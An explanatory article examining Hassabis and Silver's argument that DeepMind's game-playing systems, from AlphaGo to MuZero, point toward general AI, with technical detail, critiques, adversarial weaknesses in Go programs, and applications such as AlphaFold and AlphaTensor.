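# The case made by Demis Hassabis and David Silver that game-playing AI leads toward general AI

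## What Hassabis and Silver claimed

Between 2016 and 2020 DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced five programs that play games at or near the level of the best human players. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and ran the company, and David Silver, who led much of the research, presented the programs as steps toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can learn and perform the full range of intellectual tasks a human can. Their reason was that the programs used general-purpose methods, so the same learning procedure could run on many different problems.

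| System | Announced | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | January 2016 | Beat professional players at the board game Go after learning from human games and from games against itself |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | Learned Go with no human games at all |
| AlphaZero | December 2017 | Applied one algorithm to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) |
| AlphaStar | January 2019 | Beat professionals at the video game StarCraft II |
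| MuZero | 2019, full paper December 2020 | Learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games without being given the rules |

Both men came to AI through games. Hassabis was a child chess prodigy who worked on the video games *Theme Park* and *Black & White* and then founded his own studio, according to The Verge's March 2016 interview, *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*. He took a doctorate in neuroscience, co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that he gave up the chief executive's post in August 2026 to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet.

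Silver programmed games for five years before he returned to university for a doctorate on computer Go. In *David Silver*, an April 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he recalled that the Go programs of the time were poor. In 2000 the strongest of them lost to a nine-year-old who had given it nine free moves. Strong players judge a Go position largely by intuition, and Silver thought a program with something like that intuition could solve many other problems too. He became one of DeepMind's first employees and led the AlphaGo team. He received the 2019 ACM Computing Prize for that work, according to Communications of the ACM. Kahn (2026) reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 for his own London start-up, Ineffable Intelligence, and kept his professorship at University College London.

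### How such a program learns

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. The game has more possible positions than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no program can examine every continuation. AlphaGo chose its moves by tree search, which means looking ahead through possible sequences of moves. It kept the search small with two neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of numbers that training adjusts. The policy network estimated which moves were promising, so the search could ignore the others. The value network estimated the chance of winning from a given position, so the search could stop long before the end of the game.

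Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, explained where those estimates came from. The team began with supervised learning, which is training on examples that come with the right answer. After training on 30 million moves from expert games, the policy network predicted the human's move 57% of the time. The team then switched to reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error in which actions that lead to reward become more likely. The program was rewarded for winning games against a copy or earlier version of itself, which is called self-play.

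Satinder Singh, a reinforcement learning specialist at the University of Michigan, gave the usual reason for the second stage, self-play, in Nextgov's *DeepMind Has a Bigger Plan for Its Newest Go-Playing AI*. He said that a program that only imitates people can at best equal them, while self-play can find something new. Much of what Hassabis and Silver went on to claim depends on this difference.

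### The statements, January 2016 to December 2020

DeepMind made AlphaGo public on 27 January 2016 with a paper in the journal *Nature* and two nearly identical posts, one by Silver and Hassabis and one by Hassabis alone. They reported that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. But for Silver and Hassabis, "the most significant aspect of all this" was that AlphaGo used "general machine learning techniques", where older expert systems used hand-crafted rules. Because these methods were "general purpose", they hoped the methods might one day help with problems "from climate modelling to complex disease analysis". Hassabis (2016) expressed the same hope in *AlphaGo*.

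A month later, in a lecture at Oxford, Hassabis (2016) was bolder. He said DeepMind's mission was to solve intelligence and then use it to "solve everything else". He used the term AGI for the kind of AI the company wanted to build, and contrasted it with Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could not have played noughts and crosses without a complete rewrite. He made the strongest claim of the period when he argued that reinforcement learning "would be sufficient" for human-level intelligence if researchers could make it work perfectly. As evidence, he said that animals, including humans, learn by reinforcement, and that studies of monkeys in the 1990s had found dopamine neurons carrying out a form of it.

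In March AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the best Go player of the previous decade, by four games to one in Seoul. DeepMind's post afterwards, reprinted on the website History of Information, is more careful in tone than the Oxford lecture. DeepMind called the win "one small, albeit significant, step" and said that "we're still a long way from a machine that can learn to flexibly perform" everything a human can, which it called the hallmark of true AGI. It again described its methods as "general purpose", but hoped to apply "some of these techniques" elsewhere.

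In *DeepMind's work in 2016*, the company's three founders, Hassabis, Suleyman and Legg (2017), again paired ambition with caution. They wrote that they needed "general-purpose learning systems" able to work out a problem from scratch, and that they remained "a long way" from anything most people would call intelligence. They also reported a first practical result, crediting "AlphaGo-like techniques" with savings in the cooling of Google's data centres. When DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition in 2017, Hassabis and Silver announced, in a statement quoted by Digital Trends, that the team would move on to "advanced general algorithms that could one day help scientists".

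AlphaGo Zero, in October 2017, gave them a better example. It began with random play and no human games, and within three days it was strong enough to win 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, called it "a critical step" while conceding that "it is still early days". They wrote that society could benefit if similar techniques worked on "other structured problems", such as protein folding, energy use or the search for new materials. The word "structured" limits this claim to problems that, like Go, have clear rules and a clear goal.

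Hassabis and Silver were less guarded with the press. In a report that Nextgov carried, Hassabis called AlphaGo "a big step for us towards building general purpose learning algorithms". He listed the next uses as "Drug discovery, proteins, quantum chemistry, material design", with a room-temperature superconductor as the holy grail. Silver said that by doing without human data the team had "removed the constraints of human knowledge". The same report quoted Tim Salimans, a researcher at the rival company OpenAI, who thought AlphaGo Zero was about as general as the state of the art then allowed. He said it was "certainly not general enough to directly apply to these other problems", but might be a first step toward solving them. *It’s able to create knowledge itself*, a Guardian article reprinted in the South China Morning Post, reported that AlphaGo Zero was already working out how proteins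 fold, and that Hassabis expected its descendants to work beside human scientists and doctors within a decade.

According to Nature (2017), Silver acknowledged the same week that wider use in the real world would require learning from less data and experience. A program would also have to learn the rules for itself. Hassabis was "pretty sure" that AlphaGo Zero could eventually do this, though training would take much longer.

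Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) described AlphaZero's algorithm as "general" in the title of their paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. The single algorithm reached superhuman strength in three games, starting from random play and given only the rules. *Science* published the full evaluation a year later, and Hassabis told reporters that "Alpha Zero is a stepping stone for us all the way to general AI" (VentureBeat, 2018). Silver called AlphaGo's victory in Seoul the beginning of a journey toward "a general-purpose learning system" and AlphaZero the next step.

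Hassabis and Silver hedged the claim substantially in writing. In *AlphaZero*, a post that Hassabis co-wrote, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) admitted that AI systems could master particular skills while "often failing when presented with even slightly modified tasks". They called AlphaZero "an important step towards overcoming this problem". Two months later, Silver was even more candid about the limits in MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019). He said that success in chess and Go had taken "a massive amount of computer power dedicated to that one task", whereas people don't need another 2,000 years to work out how to play a game when its rules change. He added that covering the full range of the human mind was "still a long way off".

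In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and they see only part of the map. In a January post, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the team, which included both men, wrote that games of increasing complexity "capture different elements of intelligence required to solve scientific and real-world problems", and that AlphaStar's techniques "could be useful" in weather prediction, climate modelling and language understanding. By October AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players. In a second post, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the team made a stronger claim, calling the results "strong evidence that general-purpose learning techniques can scale AI systems" to complex, changing environments with many actors. The program had not started from nothing; the team wrote that learning human strategies had been "key to unlocking AlphaStar's performance".

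The last announcement in the series was of MuZero, a system that worked without being given the rules. AlphaZero's search needed a simulator, a program that computes exactly what follows from any action, as the rules of chess allow. Few real problems come with one. MuZero learned its own model, covering only what mattered for choosing the next move. In *MuZero*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020), including Hassabis and Silver, called it "a significant step forward in the pursuit of general-purpose algorithms". They wrote that its ideas "may pave the way" to robotics, industrial systems and other settings where the rules are unknown.

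Silver linked the work more directly to the world outside games. "The real world is messy and complicated", he said in the BBC's *DeepMind's AI agent MuZero could turbocharge YouTube*, and DeepMind now had a system "able to build its own understanding of how the world works". *DeepMind unveils new details of game-mastering A.I* (Kahn, 2020) reports that he called that understanding an "internal fiction", which is good enough so long as it matches reality when the program uses it. His most concrete prospect was more modest. Early experiments with MuZero-like algorithms had shown that a 5% saving in bandwidth for compressed video might be possible.

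### A general method and a general agent

The word "general" has two meanings in these statements. A general-purpose method is a learning procedure that people can use on many different problems, usually by training it afresh on each. A general agent is a single trained system that handles many different tasks, including new ones, without retraining for each. A general-purpose method can be used to train one system to play chess and another to play Go, whereas a general agent would play both and could start playing a third game once it was told the rules.

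AlphaZero was one algorithm used to train a separate network for each game. In the 2018 post, Silver and colleagues called it "a single system that taught itself from scratch how to master" chess, shogi and Go, which a reader could fairly take to mean one program that knew all three games. In the 2017 technical paper, they had stated that "we trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for each game". Each network started from random numbers and learned only its own game, but the algorithm and nearly all its settings were the same for all three. According to the 2018 post, training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go.

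Nobody hid this, and sharing an algorithm was a real advance on Deep Blue. Deep Blue would have needed new code to play another game, while AlphaZero needed only new training. But Hassabis himself had blurred the distinction between a system and its algorithms in Oxford, when he defined generality as "the same system or same set of algorithms" working across many tasks. Google DeepMind (2026) has since drawn the distinction sharply. In a March essay, it called its scientific models "highly specialized" and wrote that fundamental breakthroughs would require general AI systems.

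### The argument in four premises

Neither man ever set the case out step by step. Pieced together from five years of posts, lectures and interviews, it runs as follows.

1. Games exercise abilities that real problems need, and they make progress cheap to measure. StarCraft, for example, demands planning under hidden information, with consequences that may arrive an hour later. On measurement, Hassabis argued that games supply unlimited training data, let researchers test thousands of agents at once and keep score. They also guard against a bias he thought had held the field back, in which researchers design tests that happen to suit their own algorithms.

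2. Each system mastered as much as its predecessor or more, with less built in. Schrittwieser and colleagues drew this as a chart. AlphaGo, at one end, plays only Go and needs human games, specialist knowledge and the rules. MuZero, at the other, plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari and needs none of the three.

3. The same methods solve real problems. In 2016 this was a hope, and by 2020 DeepMind was citing applications in chemistry and quantum physics. How far the best-known example belongs on the list was unclear even then. The BBC reported that DeepMind had made its breakthrough in protein folding by adapting the game techniques, while Kahn wrote that the protein research had so far not relied on them.

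4. Search and learning from experience are therefore a necessary part of AGI or, in a stronger version, enough for it. For search, Schrittwieser and colleagues appealed to the place of planning in human intelligence. For learning, Silver argued in the Lex Fridman Podcast that a program can get beyond human performance only by coming to understand a problem for itself. The stronger version is the one now associated with Silver, who has defended it at length since 2021, but Hassabis had already asserted it of reinforcement learning in Oxford. The two versions differ in what they leave room for. If search and learning from experience are merely necessary, AGI may also need other ingredients, such as a large stock of knowledge taken from human writing. If they are enough, it could do without them.

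## Whether the game systems became more general

From AlphaGo to MuZero, DeepMind kept removing knowledge that people had supplied, and the programs did not get weaker. The papers document this well because they list what went into each program. It is harder to say how far the result applies beyond board games, or how much the programs had learned about the games they won.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

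The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol had trained on expert human games. It also took hand-made features of the position as input, and its search judged positions partly by playing them out quickly to the end. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that AlphaGo Zero used none of these. Its input was just the stones on the board and the recent history of play, and a single network produced both the policy and the value.

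The program learned from whole games against itself instead of human games. In each position, it runs a tree search guided by its network, and the search usually finds a better move than the network would pick alone. Training then shifts the network's policy toward the search's moves and its value estimate toward the actual result of the game. The better network makes the next round of searches stronger, and the cycle repeats.

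A search consists of many simulations, each a walk down the tree of possible moves. At every step the simulation takes the move with the highest total of Q and U, where

$$U(s,a) = c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here P is the probability the network gives to move a in position s, and N is the number of times the search has tried that move. Q is the average value of the positions those tries reached. The sum counts all the tries from the position, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. U is large for a move that the network gives a high probability and the search has tried few times, and it shrinks each time the search tries that move.

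Suppose, with invented numbers, that a position has three possible moves, c is 1, and the search has run 16 simulations.

| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.43 |

Move A has the best average, but the next simulation tries B because B has had few visits. Say that simulation reaches a poor position, worth 0.10. B's average falls to 0.40 and its total to about 0.65, so the following simulation goes back to A. If the search stopped here, the visits would be 11, 4 and 2, or roughly 65%, 24% and 12%. The network began with 60%, 30% and 10%. Training moves the network's figures toward the search's, so it will give B less weight next time. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, in about 0.4 seconds.

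Training reduces a single quantity:

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared difference between the predicted value v and the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second grows as the policy p differs more from the search's probabilities π. The last keeps the network's weights, θ, small so that it does not just memorise its games.

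AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself before it won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on expert moves. This network predicted human moves better than the self-taught one, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day.

The 100–0 score makes removing the human games look more effective than it was. An intermediate version, AlphaGo Master, had the new network design and training loop but kept the human games and hand-made features. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, the Lee version rated 3,739, Master 4,858 and a longer-trained AlphaGo Zero 5,185. Most of the gain therefore came while the human knowledge was still in place. AlphaGo Zero showed that this knowledge was unnecessary, which matters more for generality than the margin of victory does. However,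 the system still needed search. Without it, the finished network rated only 3,055, slightly below the AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui.

AlphaGo Zero was still designed for Go. It relied on the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its meaning, it assumed that every game ends in a win or a loss, and the team had tuned its search for Go. AlphaZero did not use these symmetries, allowed for draws, and used the same settings for all three of its games, except for the amount of random noise that makes the program try unusual moves. The team scaled that noise to the typical number of legal moves in each game. Chess was a real test because it suits this kind of network less well than Go does. As Silver and colleagues pointed out in the 2017 paper, a pawn's options depend on where it stands, and a queen can act across the whole board.

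AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none in its first match against Stockfish, a champion chess program, according to the Chess Programming Wiki, which also notes criticism of the playing conditions and a possible hardware advantage. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues reported in 2018 that AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest in a later 1,000-game match with longer time limits. They reported that it also beat a newer development version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book. In shogi, it won 91.2% of its games against the champion program Elmo.

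AlphaZero's look-ahead used the rules in three places: to work out the position after each move, to list the legal moves, and to recognise the end of the game. MuZero replaced all three with a learned model. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built that model from three functions:

- The representation function turns what the program has observed, such as recent board positions or screen images, into an internal state, which is a large set of numbers.
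- The dynamics function takes an internal state and a possible action, and gives the next internal state and the immediate reward.
- The prediction function takes an internal state and gives a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network did.

To look three moves ahead, MuZero encodes the current position as an internal state, predicts the next state three times in a row, and evaluates each state. Training penalises only wrong predictions of rewards, values and policies, so the internal states don't have to resemble the board and can leave out whatever does not affect those predictions.

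MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. On 57 Atari games its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, and it outscored R2D2, the previous best system, on 42 of them. This is the best evidence that DeepMind's method was becoming more general, since systems that did not plan had previously done best on Atari. Planning helped less in Atari than in Go, however. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that extra search stopped improving Atari scores after about 100 simulations, and that MuZero played well even with one.

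MuZero also still needed an environment where it could easily practise at length. It got the legal moves in the current position from the actual game, and it learned from how the game responded to its play. This took 20 billion frames for each Atari game, which is more than ten years of play at 60 frames a second. That much trial and error would be hard to carry out with a robot or in a chemistry laboratory.

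### AlphaStar does not fit the sequence

DeepMind's chart of progress from AlphaGo to MuZero had to leave out AlphaStar, because AlphaStar returned to learning from human games, which AlphaGo Zero had abandoned, and did not use the tree search that had made AlphaGo Zero strong. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained it to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. Imitation alone placed it above 84% of ranked human players. Reinforcement learning then took it above 99.8%, but the team still penalised it during that stage for straying from the imitated policy.

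Human games mattered so much to AlphaStar because StarCraft offers so many choices. AlphaStar had about 10^26 possible choices at each step and made thousands of choices in a game. A program that has learned to fight with ground units, for example, would benefit from switching to aircraft only after a long and precise series of actions, and its clumsy first attempts would make it lose more often. Random trial and error is very unlikely to discover that series, but a program can learn it from human games.

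AlphaStar also played without tree search. The team wanted to avoid the errors that come from looking ahead with an imperfect model, and StarCraft hides much of the opponent's activity. Search can still work when information is hidden. In *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, Schmid (2021) describes how DeepStack, which he helped build, combined search with learned values to beat professionals at no-limit poker. But DeepStack needed a new kind of search, and MuZero's search did not cover games with hidden information.

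The claim that each system did as much as the last with less built in holds for four of the five systems. AlphaStar, the exception, supports the looser claim that learning methods can handle a much messier game if people give them a good starting point.

### How much the games left out

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, argued in *AlphaGo, in Context* (2017) that Go is unusually convenient for AI. Nothing in the game is random or hidden, the moves are discrete, and a perfect simulator exists. Games are short and have a clear winner, and a large archive of human play was available to start from. Few real-world tasks have all of these properties, and picking objects off a shelf with a robot has hardly any of them.

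DeepMind's later systems removed some of the conditions on Karpathy's list. AlphaGo Zero, published five months after he wrote, learned without an archive of human games. MuZero did not need a perfect simulator for its look-ahead, and AlphaStar played without full information. No single system did all three, and all of them still had a clear score and practically unlimited practice. Hassabis had praised games for these two conditions. They make games good for research, but they also make success in games a weak guide to problems where nobody can easily tell whether an attempt worked.

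Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, disputed that AlphaGo Zero had started from a blank slate. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he pointed out that people had built in the tree search and chosen a network structure suited to a board. DeepMind's own paper supports him on the facts. Silver and colleagues listed the knowledge that someone would have to replace for another game: the rules, the scoring, the grid-shaped input and the symmetries. AlphaZero and MuZero needed less of this knowledge, but they kept the search. Still, a built-in search that works for chess, Go and *Ms. Pac-Man* is a general-purpose method. Marcus's point counts against the phrase "from scratch" and any suggestion that the systems succeeded through learning alone.

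François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, raised a more fundamental objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of generality, because developers can produce skill by building in enough knowledge or providing enough practice. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. AlphaZero looks narrow by that standard, because its separate networks shared nothing they had learned and generating their practice games took 5,000 specialised chips.

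A few weeks before AlphaStar's evaluation, the game's publisher changed the set of maps in use, which accidentally tested how general the program was. Vinyals and colleagues did not retrain it, and restricted it to the four maps that remained from the old set. This gave it no unfair advantage, because human players must also choose at least four maps, but a strong human does not need retraining to play on a new map.

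Later systems needed less practice. A version of MuZero that reused old games reached a median of 731% of the human score with a hundredth of the frames the original used. EfficientZero, another descendant of MuZero, beat the human average on Atari after two hours of play, according to Unverzagt (2023), in *Agents Explore the Environment Beyond Good Actions to Improve Their Model*. These results address only part of Chollet's complaint about experience, because learning one game quickly is different from carrying knowledge over to the next.

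Outside specialists who admired the work mostly admired the method. Satinder Singh, who reviewed the AlphaGo Zero paper for *Nature*, told Nextgov that it was "a really pleasing, pure reinforcement learning success". Tim Salimans had doubts about applying the method directly elsewhere, but he valued its simplicity because a simple method takes less effort to adapt to a new problem. In the textbook *Learning to Play*, which has a preface from 2020, Plaat (2026) describes the whole line of game research as progress from narrow intelligence "towards somewhat more general intelligence". "Somewhat more general" seems right for the method, but the trained programs stayed as narrow as before.

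### Weak play that beats superhuman programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that a program can play Go at a superhuman level without understanding the game. They trained an opponent purely on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero did. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

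The opponent won by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounding the ring and capturing it. It won 97% of games against KataGo searching with 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. With ten million simulations per move, which take over an hour on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. KataGo usually rated its chance of winning above 99% until just before the capture. The opponent was weak by ordinary standards, and human amateurs beat it.

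One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and won even after giving it nine free stones. Other people have since beaten several more leading programs the same way. DeepMind never released AlphaZero, but a separate team attacked a private replica. Wang and colleagues report that this team's attacking program won 90% of games when the replica did not search and 65% when the replica used 800 simulations.

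KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from ring positions. This stopped the original attack, but a retrained one succeeded. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested more of this training and two other defenses, and ring attacks beat every resulting program. One defense trained the attacker and defender in turn over nine rounds. The other was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a network design that processes images differently, in case the old design had caused the weakness.

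| Defence | Attacker's win rate | Defender's simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 4,096 |
| Ring positions in training, to May 2023 | 47% | 4,096 |
| The same, to December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same, to May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The repairs made each program nearly immune to the exact attacks it had trained on, and new attacks were often harder to find. One attacker beat the nine-round defender in 81% of games at 512 simulations, but in only 4% at 4,096. Slightly different rings still worked, however, although a human player sees at once that they are the same thing. KataGo had evidently learned a way to judge whether a group of stones is safe that works in the positions good players reach, but not a general rule.

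With the network design ruled out, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an opponent that evaluates positions exactly as the program does will rarely explore those that both misjudge. Unverzagt produced the same failure in a MuZero-style program that learned noughts and crosses. Across all possible positions, it made about 340 bad decisions on average, many of them in positions that competent play never reaches. When it had to make some random moves early in its training games, the figure dropped to about one.

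The flaw in KataGo weakens the case for using games to measure progress in AI. KataGo had been in public use for three years, including by professionals, and the flaw had not shown up in its ratings or win rates. The flaw also makes AlphaStar's departure from plain self-play look wiser. AlphaStar's training league included programs trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones, and Tseng and colleagues describe such varied opponents as a promising defence. We don't know whether the league protected AlphaStar, because it played its ranked games under anonymous accounts and nobody had the chance to study it and plan against it.

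## Whether the methods carried over to science and computing

The third premise is that the methods behind the game systems also solve real problems. The work on games could carry over in three ways. DeepMind could reuse AlphaZero's or MuZero's algorithm, a cycle of search and training. It could reuse only the general approach, in which a neural network guides a search through a huge number of possibilities. Or it could bring only the people, money and confidence it had gained from the games.

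The same company built every system described below, so people, money and confidence carried over to all of them, but the algorithm and the general approach did not always carry over.

| System | Problem | Game algorithm reused? | Network guiding a search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold (2018) | Predicting protein structures | No | Loosely |
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | Predicting protein structures | No | No |
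| AlphaTensor (2022) | Multiplying matrices | AlphaZero, with additions | Yes |
| MuZero (2022) | Compressing video | MuZero, adapted | Yes |
| AlphaDev (2023) | Sorting short lists | AlphaZero, with additions | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Improving computer programs | No | Loosely |

DeepMind's most important scientific success, AlphaFold 2, owes the least to the algorithms that won at Go.

### AlphaFold

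A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. *Know when to fold ’em* (Kahn, 2020) cites an estimate that finding a single shape with X-rays takes about a year and $120,000. Hassabis became interested in predicting the shapes by computer because of Foldit, an online puzzle game he heard about in 2009. Players with no training in biology folded proteins for points, and they sometimes did better than the algorithms of the time. In Seoul in March 2016, once DeepMind had won the match against Lee, Hassabis told Silver that the company could solve protein folding: "I am sure we can do that now."

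According to Kahn, the team's first instinct was to use reinforcement learning, as in Go. This proved difficult because a protein has even more possible folds than Go has moves. AlphaGo had also improved largely by playing itself, but protein folding has no opponent. "You're sort of playing against Nature," Hassabis said.

The lack of an opponent can't fully explain why AlphaFold didn't use AlphaZero's algorithm, because AlphaTensor and AlphaDev later used it on problems with only one player. There was also no quick, reliable way to score a trial fold, since computer models of the physics were often wrong and a laboratory test took months. But biologists had already worked out about 170,000 protein structures and put them in a public database, so the team switched to supervised learning, using those structures as the right answers.

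Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) describes the resulting system. Neural networks predicted the distance between every pair of amino acids in a protein and the angles between the chemical bonds that join them. The program combined these predictions into a score for any proposed shape, then improved a shape by gradient descent, making many small changes, each in the direction that raises the score. The method carried over in a loose sense, since neural networks guided a search. But the program didn't use tree search, and the networks learned from laboratory results rather than from the program's own attempts.

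DeepMind entered AlphaFold in the 2018 round of CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have found but not yet published. It had the best score on 25 of the 43 hardest proteins, while the next team led on three. But AlphaFold matched laboratory accuracy on only about three of the contest's 104 targets.

For the 2020 round, the team started again and built AlphaFold 2, a single network that compared a protein's sequence with those of related proteins and directly produced a finished structure. It relied on attention, which lets a network give some parts of its input more weight than others. AlphaFold 2 dropped the separate search for a shape that fit the predictions, so the successful system resembled AlphaGo less than its predecessor did.

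AlphaFold 2's median score at CASP was 92 out of 100, and the organisers treat 90 as equal to laboratory methods. John Moult, who runs CASP, at first suspected that DeepMind had seen the answers. He arranged a test on a protein whose structure the biologist Andrei Lupas had failed to work out for almost a decade. Lupas used AlphaFold 2's prediction to find the structure in half an hour. Venki Ramakrishnan, a Nobel laureate in structural biology, called the system "a stunning advance".

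In 2017, newspapers reported that DeepMind was already applying AlphaGo Zero to proteins. DeepMind later achieved the expected success with proteins, but with a different method. AlphaFold 2 depended on decades of human data, whereas DeepMind had celebrated AlphaGo Zero for learning without any.

Hassabis sees a closer connection between Go and protein folding. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he compares the 10^300 possible shapes of an average protein with the 10^170 possible positions in Go. In both cases, he argues, a neural network learned enough of the underlying pattern to narrow the search to a small, plausible part of the possibilities. This reasonably explains why learning helps with both problems, but it also applies to most uses of neural networks on problems too large to enumerate, including many that did not draw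 on the work on Go.

The link through people and money is much easier to show. Google DeepMind lists Silver and Hassabis among those who worked on the 2018 version of AlphaFold. DeepMind's success at Atari games had helped attract Google, which bought the company for a reported £400 million, and Alphabet then covered its losses, £470 million in 2018 alone. Hassabis also told Kahn that the protein work had stalled and recovered as the Go and StarCraft projects had. He handled all of them by alternating between pushing a system as hard as possible and giving researchers time for untried ideas. AlphaFold might never have existed without the game programs, but that would be because of how DeepMind grew, which is weak evidence that a Go-playing algorithm is general.

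### AlphaTensor and the multiplication of matrices

AlphaTensor is a much better example for Hassabis and Silver. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly, in graphics, in scientific calculations and in neural networks themselves. Each entry in the result combines a row of the first matrix, A, with a column of the second, B. For two-by-two matrices, the top right entry of the result, C, is

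$$c_{12} = a_{11}b_{12} + a_{12}b_{22}$$

Each of the four entries takes two multiplications, which makes eight. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

$$\begin{aligned}
m_1 &= (a_{11}+a_{22})(b_{11}+b_{22}) & m_5 &= (a_{11}+a_{12})\,b_{22}\\
m_2 &= (a_{21}+a_{22})\,b_{11} & m_6 &= (a_{21}-a_{11})(b_{11}+b_{12})\\
m_3 &= a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22}) & m_7 &= (a_{12}-a_{22})(b_{21}+b_{22})\\
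m_4 &= a_{22}(b_{21}-b_{11})
\end{aligned}$$

$$\begin{aligned}
c_{11} &= m_1+m_4-m_5+m_7 & c_{12} &= m_3+m_5\\
c_{21} &= m_2+m_4 & c_{22} &= m_1-m_2+m_3+m_6
\end{aligned}$$

Adding m₃ and m₅ cancels the two a₁₁b₂₂ terms and leaves c₁₂. Strassen's method saves a multiplication by using most of the products twice. It needs more additions, but the entries of a matrix can themselves be blocks of numbers, and multiplying large blocks takes far more work than adding them. Repeating the method inside each block saves one multiplication in eight at every level. For N-by-N matrices, the work then grows as N^2.807 instead of N^3.

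*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned the search for such algorithms into a single-player game. For two-by-two matrices A and B with product C, the board is a four-by-four-by-four block of numbers. It has a 1 wherever the product of an entry of A and an entry of B belongs in an entry of C, and 0 everywhere else, so it starts with eight 1s. Each move is one multiplication. The player chooses which entries of A to combine, which entries of B to combine, and which entries of C receive the product, and the program subtracts the effect of that choice from the board. The player wins when the board contains only zeros. Each move loses a point, because the aim is to use as few multiplications as possible.

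The ordinary method clears one 1 per move and takes eight moves. Opening with Strassen's m₃ instead clears the 1 for a₁₁b₁₂ in c₁₂ but puts three unwanted numbers elsewhere on the board, leaving ten entries to clear, up from eight. Later moves clear several entries at once. A player who only counted the remaining entries would never open this way. As in Go, judging such a position takes an estimate of how the game will end and some looking ahead.

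AlphaTensor therefore kept AlphaZero's policy, value, tree search and training cycle, but it also needed many additions. Most versions of the game offer over a trillion possible moves, compared with a few hundred in Go, so the network proposes a sample of moves instead of rating them all. Fawzi and colleagues designed a new network for this kind of board and had the program play each puzzle in many equivalent forms. They also mixed in supervised learning on five million invented puzzles, which are easy to make by choosing the moves first and working out the starting board from them. These additions substantially improved on plain AlphaZero. Google DeepMind (2022) wrote that the task "significantly departs from traditional games".

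AlphaTensor was in one respect more general than AlphaZero, which used a separate network for each game. A single AlphaTensor network learned to handle every matrix size up to five by five, and Fawzi and colleagues found that training on all the sizes together gave better results. Learning about one size helped with others, though all the tasks were versions of a single problem.

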